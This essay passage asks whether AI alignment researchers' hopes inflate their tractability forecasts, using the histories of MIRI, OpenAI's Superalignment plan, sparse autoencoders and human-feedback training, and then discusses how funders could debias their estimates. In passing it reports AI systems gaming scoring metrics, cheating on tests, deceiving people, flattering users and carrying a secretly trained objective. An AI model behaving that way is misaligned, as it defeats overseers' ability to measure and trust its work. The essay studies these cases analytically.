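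The agenda posed mathematical questions, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved, and how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself when it can't predict what the successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics they considered tractable, meaning topics with concrete open problems on which researchers could make progress immediately. They were right about that. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a theory that partly answers the first question.

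However, solving such problems might not bring anyone closer to a safe AI system. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before AI was advanced, and thought the two would have to develop together.

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers can train today's neural networks without understanding the result, because gradient descent adjusts a network's numbers little by little until it performs well. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation that would make AI systems understandable from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which Soares signed, shows all three kinds of attraction. He thought the work had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. It suited people who liked fundamental physics and logic, and he offered recruits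 the thrill of working on a great frontier. The leaders also had a stake in the work because they had come up with the ideas themselves.

Soares then gave four reasons why the research might be tractable: MIRI's past success with similar problems, its staff's taste for foundational questions, their excitement about their current ideas, and the energy of the wider AI field. The second and third describe what attracted the staff to the work. They are weak evidence that anyone can solve a problem before a deadline, though they have some relevance, since people do better work on problems that suit them and part of the excitement was that ideas from separate projects had begun to connect. None of the arguments for tractability in the other three histories appeals so openly to attraction.

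MIRI's forecasts were hopeful but vague. Soares thought it "very possible" to clear up enough confusion about alignment before AGI arrived, and wrote that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon". He also warned that the evidence was mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations, and that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work. MIRI kept most of its results private, so outsiders had little chance to correct it.

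Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The same rate of progress might have satisfied them if they had expected more time before AGI. The verdict covered only the ideas from 2017. MIRI kept a small team on agent foundations, and in the same post it highlighted two new theories from its other research.

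MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters plainly that the research had made less concrete progress than the institute expected. Admitting failure had consequences for MIRI, which was spending more than $7 million a year. Some of its researchers left, and it put off making its case to donors until it had firmer plans.

By early 2024 MIRI had come to think that the rest of the alignment field was also very unlikely to succeed in time. It made policy and public communication its main priorities, although it thought those efforts were very unlikely to succeed too. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

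Desirability bias may have contributed to the optimism of 2018, but so may the planning fallacy. Hope does not easily explain why MIRI's leaders later concluded that nobody would find a solution in time, since few people wanted one more than they did. However, they may also have had motives for pessimism. Some readers thought they had gone too far. A commenter on the early 2024 statement pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless.

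### OpenAI's four-year plan

Jan Leike, who became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021, was much more hopeful. In a 2022 post, Leike (2022) listed five sources of optimism about the company's approach, which combined human feedback, AI assistance for the people giving it, and automated alignment research. In a forum discussion of the post, titled *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a commenter replied that alignment involves philosophy, which may be one of the hardest parts to automate.

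In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, rather than align a superintelligence directly. It would check whether people could trust this researcher, partly by training misaligned models on purpose to see if the team's methods caught them. Many copies of the researcher would then do the remaining alignment work. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced machine learning and safety researchers.

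OpenAI called this "a tractable machine learning problem" in a paragraph inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so it had a reason to sound confident. Leike also told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "pretty likely going to work", and a moment later said how good it would be if it did. This does not show that his hope caused his confidence, and he had arguments for the plan: people can often recognise good research that they could not have produced, researchers can measure progress on current models, and the first automated researcher needs only to match a human, which is a much easier target than superintelligence.

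In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, so independent experts should check whether his team had succeeded. He had chosen a four-year target because it was ambitious but might be achievable, and partly because he wanted a solution before anyone needed it. Missing the target would not prove that his honest estimate had been too optimistic.

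Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI had assumed the team would have those resources when it made its claim about tractability, so the team's end is weak evidence of whether the claim was right.

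Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working towards an automated alignment researcher. He had said on AXRP what the team should have achieved after two, three and four years, and the first two of those dates have passed.

| Due | Milestone Leike described in 2023 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Researchers know how to make an automated researcher trustworthy, and mostly engineering remains | Partly met: simple fixes worked on current models, but Leike reported little progress on vague tasks |
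| July 2026 | The automated researcher is mostly finished, if AI is capable enough | Partly met: agents beat people on some problems with measurable results |
| July 2027 | The core problems of aligning superintelligence are solved | Not yet due |

Automated researchers have advanced fastest where a computer can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak model helped train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude model then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the copies gamed the scoring in ways its researchers had not anticipated.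 According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported a broader test. Agents worked on ten kinds of familiar failure, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained. Each researcher had at most eight hours, so the result might have been different with more time. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring whether alignment research has succeeded is extremely hard, even though benchmarks can now measure many common failures.

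*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into empirical research (experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and making a particular system more aligned. The agents' successes so far have been in experiments and in fixing particular models. The 2023 plan also needs them to do sound conceptual research, which Carlsmith argues is harder for people to evaluate.

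Leike has revised his views in both directions. Early in 2025, when new models were cheating on tests and deceiving people, he became nervous and wrote a memo about it to colleagues at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after November 2025, he says the memo aged badly because simple changes to training made later models behave much better. He had never been more optimistic, and thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". But he also wrote that nobody had solved the problem of aligning systems whose actions people can't understand. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard, vaguely defined tasks, had made little progress and did not really know why. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that other specialists agree that aligning such systems is an unsolved problem.

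Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that OpenAI hopes to have a more capable automated researcher to succeed its "intern" by March 2028. That goal covers AI research in general, but the date is eight months after the 2023 plan's target date for solving superintelligence alignment.

Leike's optimism in 2023 looks partly justified. He tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful, but he expected later models to do such work. They now do it on well-measured problems. He was probably too optimistic about vaguer ones. He may have made that error because he wanted the approach to work, or because he reasonably guessed that methods that worked on easy problems would extend to hard ones.

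### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers had a breakthrough in 2023. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. In October 2023 Anthropic used the method on a tiny model and broke 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could make sense of. Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, had worried that overlapping concepts would make the whole approach a dead end, but he now considered the remaining work mainly an engineering problem.

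The next results were even more attractive. In May 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. The work offered vivid discoveries immediately and, if it succeeded, a way to catch a deceptive AI system by looking inside it. Google DeepMind also invested heavily, and in 2024 released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

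Leike had been more cautious. Before any of these results, he told AXRP that interpretability had produced no "slam dunk" on language models. He would have been impressed if it had revealed something new about a reward model, which provides the training signal for other models. He thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but that it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure every neuron exactly and change any value.

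Google DeepMind's team then tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity directly, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. In March 2025 the team published these results, cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, although it still considered them useful for some purposes. In December 2025 it described a wider move to pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers try simple methods first.

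Anthropic, by contrast, published a method in the same week of March 2025 for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer, using a close relative of sparse autoencoders. Its researchers got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The next month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on something like a full brain scan of an AI model within five to ten years.

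Google DeepMind gave up on the method despite having a large stake in it, so Anthropic's greater reputational stake may not explain the difference. The teams may instead have had different goals. Researchers who know what they are looking for, such as harmful requests, can train a probe to find it, so sparse autoencoders should help most with problems that nobody has thought of. In another exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, three teams with access to a model's internals and training data discovered an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into it, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. A fourth team without that access did not find it.

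Anthropic's goal is not yet due, and it will be hard to score because Amodei did not list the problems or define "reliably". So far, interpretability has mostly supplemented other tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes an automated audit of a model's behaviour as Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment, though the company also looked inside its models to estimate how much recognising a test improves their behaviour. The 2026 experiments with automated researchers also relied on benchmarks and behavioural audits. Sparse autoencoders have therefore become one tool among several, which is closer to what Google DeepMind's team expected than to the hopes of 2023.

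Olah's remark looks too optimistic in hindsight, but extrapolating from a tiny model to a large one is an ordinary mistake. Kahneman and Klein warned about this kind of mistake, in which success on small questions makes experts too sure about large ones. Google DeepMind's team also did what a strongly biased group would avoid. It chose a test that its favoured method could fail, compared the method with a rival that needed fewer resources, and published the failure 17 months after the first exciting results.

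### Learning from human feedback

Many theorists never found learning from human feedback attractive. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Paul Christiano, showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour was better. They trained one model to predict people's choices and a second to behave in ways the first rated highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

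The method rewards a system for looking good to people, whether or not it is good. In the researchers' own early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between an object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. MIRI thought in 2018 that even major progress on making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that training very capable systems on human feedback would probably teach them to deceive their overseers. Christiano defended the method in 2023 on the modest ground that researchers needed to get basic solutions working before they could make much progress on harder problems.

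By one standard, the method was very successful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Leike told AXRP that by July 2023 the work had grown into a project of probably more than a hundred people at OpenAI. The method is now standard in the industry, alongside newer methods in which AI systems provide some of the feedback.

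Its developers did not claim that it would solve the whole problem. OpenAI wrote in the Superalignment announcement that the method would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Leike told 80,000 Hours that a model may learn to avoid only the mistakes people would find, rather than every mistake it knows about. He had a stake in the method, having helped to invent it, but he evidently still saw its limits.

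Those limits have already caused problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It blamed the flattery partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The sceptics may still be right about far more capable systems, which nobody has been able to test, but at least some researchers were too pessimistic about current ones. David Dalrymple told Transformer that today's models are more aligned than he had expected. Theorists' lack of enthusiasm for human feedback was therefore a poor guide to how useful it would become. Their dislike of it may have lowered their estimates, or they may have been judging it against a much harder goal.

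### Critics who thought the field avoided the hard part

In July 2022 Soares reviewed several other researchers' plans, including work on eliciting latent knowledge and interpretability, and argued that nearly all of them missed the main difficulty. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point carry over to many new kinds of problem, but that its good behaviour would not. In his view, a plan that ignored this could work as intended and still end in disaster.

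John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related charge in December 2024. He compared the field to the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, people who attempt the hard problems tend to make no visible progress and drift towards easier ones, where they can publish papers and win grants. Newcomers then learn from those who switched, and researchers across the field come to believe that the easy work is what matters.

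The streetlight effect differs from wishful thinking about tractability. A wishful researcher overestimates her chance of solving a problem because the problem is important. A researcher under the streetlight correctly judges that she can solve a problem, but overestimates how much the solution will matter because she can solve it. Either habit would produce the link between importance and tractability ratings in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, so we can't tell from that link which habit is more common.

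Soares's charge is closer to overoptimism, since he thought people were overrating plans that left out an obstacle. But those people could have left it out because they disagreed with him about how AI will develop. Both critics also had a stake, as each worked on a theoretical approach that competed for money and talent with the work he criticised.

The four histories fit Wentworth's description unevenly. Human feedback and sparse autoencoders both gave quick, visible results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives measurability as one reason for its choice of problems. MIRI worked on the problems it considered most fundamental, as Wentworth recommends, but its main project stalled. That doesn't refute him, because the most important problem may also be the hardest, but it shows why researchers might prefer to start where they can tell whether they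 are making progress.

### How much four histories can prove

None of these supporters gave a numerical probability for a clearly defined result by a fixed date. "Very possible" could mean 20% or 60%, and "pretty likely" could mean 60% or 90%, so nobody can calculate how accurate these forecasts were or whether people without a stake would have made better ones.

Numerical estimates would not have helped much with so few cases. Suppose that supporters of four agendas each claimed a 40% chance of success, and that one agenda succeeded. The chance of exactly one success would be 35% if the true figure was 40%, and 41% if it was 20%. The result would therefore hardly show whether the supporters were accurate or had doubled the true chance. The cases here are also not independent, since Leike helped to develop training with human feedback and then led the Superalignment plan.

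These agendas are also not a fair sample. An agenda becomes famous partly because its supporters expect a lot from it, so famous agendas will tend to disappoint even if nobody's wishes affected the forecasts. When a modest project achieves about what its founders expected, few people write about it. Human feedback is in the sample because it became famous by succeeding, but one such case doesn't make up for the modest successes that nobody recorded.

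How an agenda appears to have fared also depends on when it is judged. At the end of 2024, with the Superalignment team gone, automated alignment research looked like a failure. By August 2026, agents were outperforming experienced researchers on some alignment problems. The Superalignment plan's four-year deadline is still seven months away, and the deadline for Amodei's bet on a full brain scan is not until the 2030s.

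Public retreats are the best evidence against a strong bias, but they are consistent with a moderate one. Suppose a researcher will abandon her agenda once she gives it less than a 10% chance of success, and each disappointing year halves her odds. The table compares a researcher who has no preference with one whose hopes triple her odds, as in the earlier five-stage example.

| Researcher | At the start | After one bad year | After two | After three |
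|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 20% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Hope triples the odds | 43% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The first researcher gives up after two years and the second after three, so a large bias would delay the decision by only a year. An outside observer would see both respond honestly to bad results. MIRI dropped its new directions about three years after starting them, and Google DeepMind's team turned away from sparse autoencoders in less than a year and a half. Both groups must have responded to evidence to some degree, but either could have started with an estimate that was much too high.

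## Asking about value and feasibility separately

A funder could try to keep researchers' hopes out of their estimates by asking about value and feasibility separately. A single question about how "promising" an agenda is, like the one Berg and colleagues asked, mixes the two. Separate questions show whether people disagree about value, feasibility, or both. But a researcher's answer to one can still influence her answer to the other, so a funder may also need to change who answers and what information they see.

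### What a single rating hides

Suppose two assessors rate the importance and tractability of work on eliciting latent knowledge, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Hana gives it 4.5 for importance and 2 for tractability, because she thinks it would transform AI oversight but nobody knows how to do it. Viktor gives it 2 for importance and 4.5 for tractability, because he expects steady progress on a problem that other methods will soon make irrelevant. If each multiplies the two ratings to judge how promising the agenda is, both get 9, and a funder who sees only the final scores will think they agree.

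The funder can also use the separate ratings to decide what to find out next. A six-month pilot study might change Hana's mind but not Viktor's, since he already expects the work to succeed. He would need an argument that the other methods will fail.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now separates value from feasibility more clearly when reviewing applications for most of its research grants. Reviewers used to score five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Under the framework in NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications*, reviewers of applications due from 25 January 2025 consider two questions: whether a project should be conducted, and whether it can be. According to CAIRIBU's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025), a guide from a urology research network, they give one score from 1 to 9 for importance and another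 for rigour and feasibility, then take both into account in an overall score. O'Brien and colleagues also used paired questions in their survey of AI experts. In both cases, the same person judges value and feasibility.

### How one answer affects the other

Asking about value and feasibility separately may not produce independent answers, because a halo effect could raise both ratings. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested a similar effect by giving people information about only one quality of a technology and checking whether their ratings of another quality changed.

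More than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, and made them seem either high or low. For example, some students read that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal regulators worked at every plant. Their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits.

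In ten of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the average rating of the unmentioned quality moved as Finucane and colleagues had predicted. Individual students were less consistent. When a text had its intended effect on the quality it described, the student's rating of the other quality moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

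Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in people's ratings of the quality the text did not mention.

| What people read about | Change in the other rating, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks fell by 0.14 |
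| High risks | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits rose by 0.74 |

The high-benefit result is the most relevant to alignment. If reading about a technology's benefits makes it seem safer, reading about how much good an agenda would do might make it seem more feasible. Playing down the benefits did not make the technologies seem riskier, so enthusiastic descriptions may distort judgments more than modest ones. But the comparison is loose, because the risk that a technology causes harm is different from the risk that a research project fails, and the participants were not experts.

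Finucane and colleagues think people consult their overall feeling about a technology when they judge its risks or its benefits. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings are the cause. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some may also be making reasonable inferences. Society tends to ban dangerous things that have little use, so learning that a permitted technology has few benefits is some reason to think it is fairly safe. This could explain why playing down the benefits did not raise the perceived risks.

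A funder who wants accurate estimates has to guard against both halo effects and desirability bias, and removing the description of the benefits could help with either.

Rushing people may make the problem worse. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 technologies and activities, from bicycles to pesticides, and gave about half of them only five seconds for each rating. Students who thought an item was more beneficial tended to think it was less risky, with an average correlation of −0.37 among those with the time limit and −0.12 among the rest, though the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. An expert who hurries through a long list of agendas may similarly rely on her general impression of each.

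A halo effect is harder to detect in real grant reviews. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* reports that reviewers' scores on five separate criteria were all positively correlated. The strongest correlation, 0.63, was between the scores for an applicant's mentor and for the research environment. A halo effect could produce this correlation, but good mentors also tend to work at good institutions. *NIH peer review*, a 2020 study, found that the separate scores completely accounted for racial disparities in the overall scores. Whatever their cause, the disparities were already present in the separate scores, so asking reviewers to judge each criterion separately had not prevented them.

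### What a separate rater would change

Suppose an agenda deserves 3 for importance and 3 for tractability, so the product is 9. An enthusiast adds half a point to both and gets 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, which is 36% too high. If someone without her enthusiasm rates tractability instead and gives it a 3, the product is 3.5 × 3 = 10.5, which is 17% too high. The remaining error comes from the importance rating, which a separate tractability rater can't correct.

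The difference could decide which agenda gets a grant. Suppose a rival agenda deserves 3.3 on both scales, which gives a product of 10.89, and so should win. It would lose to the enthusiast's 12.25 but beat the 10.5.

The error would be larger on logarithmic scales like those of 80,000 Hours, where two points represent a tenfold difference and people add the scores instead of multiplying them. An extra half point on each scale would make the agenda look about 3.2 times as good as it is. If someone else rated tractability, it would look about 1.8 times as good.

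These calculations assume that the separate rater knows as much as the enthusiast, but the people who know most about an agenda usually work on it. Suppose insiders overrate tractability by half a point on average and make random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. Suppose also that outsiders are unbiased but make random errors twice as large. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error when a funder averages several ratings.

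| Number of raters | Typical error of insiders | Typical error of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 points | 1.00 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 0.50 points |
| 16 | 0.52 points | 0.25 points |

One insider is more accurate than one outsider, despite the bias. Averaging cancels out independent random errors but does not remove the insiders' shared half-point bias, so large groups of outsiders are more accurate than large groups of insiders. A funder with access to only one or two outsiders might therefore get a worse estimate by excluding insiders.

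### Five degrees of separation

The table lists five ways to separate the two judgments, from weakest to strongest. Each is meant for a funder who also keeps the safeguards above it.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still distort the estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person two questions | A single number hiding two different judgments | Her overall impression of the agenda | One more question |
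| Ask about feasibility first, without mentioning value | A reminder of the benefits just before she judges feasibility | Benefits she already knows about | Less explanation at the start |
| Ask different people about each | One person's enthusiasm raising both ratings | Enthusiasm that the whole field shares | More raters, some of whom know less |
| Show feasibility raters the technical plan without its authors or hoped-for benefits | The influence of famous names and persuasive pitches | Raters recognising the work or liking the method | Editing, and lost evidence about the team |
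| Divide feasibility into milestones with probabilities and dates | Hope hiding behind vague words such as "tractable" | The same hope affecting every milestone | Time spent writing and judging the milestones |

Asking about feasibility first takes almost no extra effort, but the funder must also keep the benefits out of the introduction and the descriptions of each agenda. It should help most with raters who are new to an agenda, since someone who has worked on debate for years already knows why it matters. It could also distort importance ratings, because a rater who has just called a problem easy to make progress on may decide that it matters more, which is the mistake Wentworth attributes to researchers who search under the streetlight. Using different people for the two questions prevents a rater's answer to one from affecting her answer to the other.

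Decision analysts often ask different people about value and feasibility. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) describes a standard method in which experts estimate how well each option would perform on each criterion, while the people responsible for the decision say how much each criterion matters. A funder could similarly ask machine learning engineers what $2 million would achieve in debate experiments, and ask people who study catastrophic risks how much the results would matter. This works only if the engineers do not share the field's enthusiasm for debate. If everyone in alignment hopes that a method will work, the funder may have to find raters outside the field.

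Hiding the authors is meant to stop their reputations from influencing judgments of the plan. Slides in the University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* describe an NIH study of anonymised applications that suggested halo effects benefit white investigators, and warn of reviewers giving "big names a pass and unknowns extra scrutiny". Federal regulations require reviewers to evaluate the investigators and their environment, so NIH could not drop that part of the review. Reviewers now judge only whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient, instead of scoring them.

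A funder of alignment research could also show raters an anonymous plan, ask what a competent team would achieve with it, and then check separately whether the actual team is competent. But in a small field, specialists will often recognise a plan from its methods. It is also uncertain how much anonymity would help. Boudreau describes the causal evidence on scientific evaluation as limited in a review of experiments on peer review, revised in January 2026.

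Milestones replace a general impression with claims that someone can check. For an interpretability tool with $2 million over two years, a funder might ask for three probabilities:

- Within six months, the tool finds at least half of the planted faults in a small model (80%).
- If so, within a year it does the same in a model ten times larger (70%).
- If so, within two years it finds faults of a kind its developers did not know about (50%).

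The chance of reaching all three milestones is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. An enthusiast who adds ten percentage points to each would get 43%, so splitting the question does not remove her bias. But the funder could ask a different person about each milestone, and would learn after six months whether the tool had reached the first.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe two other biases that affect this kind of list. People tend to give an objective more total weight when analysts divide it into more parts, and they tend to judge an event more likely when it is divided in the same way. A list of six ways for the tool to fail could therefore make failure seem more likely than a list of two, even if both lists cover the same possibilities. People also give too much weight to convenient stand-ins for what they care about, such as the amount of pollution rather than its health effects. Planted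 faults are a stand-in for the faults that matter, so a funder who gets precise forecasts about them may forget how little they show about a far more capable system.

### What decision analysts have tested

No published study appears to have compared these five arrangements for judging alignment agendas. The experiments by Finucane and colleagues and by Efendic and colleagues are evidence that one judgment can affect another, but they did not test the remedies. Most support for the remedies comes from professional practice and research on hiring.

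Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call a bias motivational if the desirability of an event, consequence or choice influences the judgment. Wishful thinking is one example, and they consider all such biases hard to correct. By contrast, people who rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone usually accept that they are wrong once someone explains the logic. A researcher who hopes her agenda will succeed has made no logical mistake that anyone can point out.

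Their suggested remedies include consulting several experts with different views, avoiding emotionally loaded descriptions, and estimating the parts of a problem separately. They also recommend hypothetical bets. Suppose Ruth, the interpretability lead, says her tool is equally likely to find more or less than 60% of the planted faults. An analyst asks which outcome she would rather bet on, for the same prize. If she prefers "less", her true estimate is below 60%, and she should lower her stated estimate until she has no preference. The bet can reveal that her stated estimate is higher than what she believes, but it won't help if her belief is itself too optimistic.

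Montibeller and von Winterfeldt called the testing of remedies for motivational biases "a virtually unexplored field" in 2015. Researchers had tested only one remedy, scoring rules such as the Brier score, and the results were mixed, largely because these rules barely penalise inaccurate estimates. For example, a researcher who believes her agenda has a 30% chance of success but reports 40% worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22. They also found only anecdotal evidence that people bias their estimates to favour an option they prefer, which is the bias that would matter most to a funder of alignment research.

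Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a more complete procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A committee first lists the few qualities that matter most to its decision. Its members then score each quality separately, using only the evidence relevant to it, and do not discuss the overall decision until they have all the scores. For a company considering an acquisition, Kahneman and his colleagues suggest asking how strongly the evidence on each quality favours the deal, leaving aside how important that quality is. They also recommend starting with any quality that could rule an option out, such as whether a new technology will work.

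The idea came from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman was working for the Israeli army, whose interviewers gave each recruit one overall rating that predicted success poorly. He had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. The average of these scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings. Interviewers' intuitive judgments were also useful when made after scoring the traits, and combining those judgments with the scores gave the best predictions. Dozens of later studies of hiring have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

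There is much less evidence that the protocol improves decisions about strategy or research. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe a venture capital firm that adopted it, partly to keep an impressive product demonstration from leading investors to overrate a company's managers. The firm scored founders against others it had met, because investors could read a word like "strong" as either praise or doubt. Members of the firm believed the protocol had improved several investment decisions, but measuring its effects would take years.

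The protocol may also be better at reducing random differences between judges than at reducing a bias they share. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a later description by Kahneman and Sibony, says the primary objective is to reduce this random variation, which they call noise. If every member of a committee hopes that automated alignment research will work, that hope could raise every score, even though scoring the agenda's qualities separately would stop one exciting result from dominating the discussion.

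### Judging feasibility without knowing the purpose

A researcher could object that nobody can judge whether an agenda is feasible without knowing what counts as success. An interpretability tool might be good enough to help engineers fix ordinary faults but useless for catching an AI system that is trying to deceive them. If a funder hides the tool's purpose, raters may assume an easier goal and overestimate the agenda's feasibility.

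Raters need to know the goal, but they don't need to know how much good reaching it would do. The funder could ask them to estimate the chance that a team with $2 million and two years will build a tool that finds 90% of the planted faults in a named model, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of tests. Whoever chooses those numbers must think about what the tool is for. Raters don't need to be told those reasons, although a specialist will probably guess them.

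Asking about value and feasibility separately works less well for agendas whose goals are hard to specify. In agent foundations, a rater can't judge whether a definition is good enough without knowing what it is for. A funder could instead ask about the chance of proving a particular theorem, but a valid proof might not make any system safer.

The funder therefore also needs to know how much of the problem each project would solve if it reached its goal. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of succeeding and would then solve 5% of the problem, and another has a 20% chance and would solve 30%. The expected progress is 3% of the problem for the first and 6% for the second. A funder who asked only about feasibility would prefer the first project, although the second is expected to achieve twice as much.

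Soares's criticism of other researchers' plans was mostly about this question. Hiding an agenda's purpose from raters can't protect their answers from bias, because they have to consider that purpose to answer.

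## Other corrections, and what they might cost

A funder who can't hide an agenda's purpose from raters can still try to correct their estimates by asking researchers to argue against themselves, comparing agendas with similar past projects, scoring forecasts, or consulting critics, outsiders and AI models. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on estimates of alignment agendas, and the evidence from other fields is uneven. Correcting researchers completely could also hurt the field, which may do better if some of its members stay attached to unpopular ideas.

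### Considering the opposite

The quickest correction takes a few minutes. Before deciding how much a result proves, a researcher imagines the opposite result and asks whether she would have judged the study the same way.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions for reducing bias in two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, students with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their views. Asking some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to reduce this bias. The experimenters asked others to check at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had supported the other side, and this worked much better. The second experiment had similar results for people testing their first impressions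 of someone's personality.

The method can also help experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer mentioned a price to car experts and then asked them to value a used car. Hearing a price first tends to pull estimates towards it, but the pull was weaker when the experts first listed reasons why the price might be wrong.

Suppose Ruth, the interpretability lead from the earlier examples, learns that her tool found 70% of the faults planted in a model. She could ask what she would have thought of the test if the tool had found only 20%. If she would have dismissed that result by calling the planted faults unrealistic, she shouldn't treat the 70% as strong evidence either.

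This helps Ruth judge the evidence she has, but she still won't know what is in the critical papers she never read. She might also list a few weak objections, answer them easily and become more confident. And if she had no bias to begin with, listing only reasons for failure could make her estimate too low.

### Base rates from similar projects

A forecaster can instead start from how often similar projects have succeeded, and adjust that rate only for specific reasons. Kahneman used to describe a team he belonged to in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Everyone on the team, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert knew, but hadn't used that knowledge in the estimate, that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's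 team took another eight years.

The clinical investigators in Benjamin and colleagues' survey would have made much better forecasts with a base rate. Only 13.4% of their own trials finished on time, compared with 27% of similar past trials. If they had all answered 27%, their average Brier score would have been 0.134 × 0.73² + 0.866 × 0.27², or about 0.13, instead of 0.52.

Telling researchers the base rate may not be enough, since the NeurIPS authors knew the past acceptance rate and were still far too optimistic. A funder would probably do better to start from the base rate herself and ask researchers to justify each adjustment.

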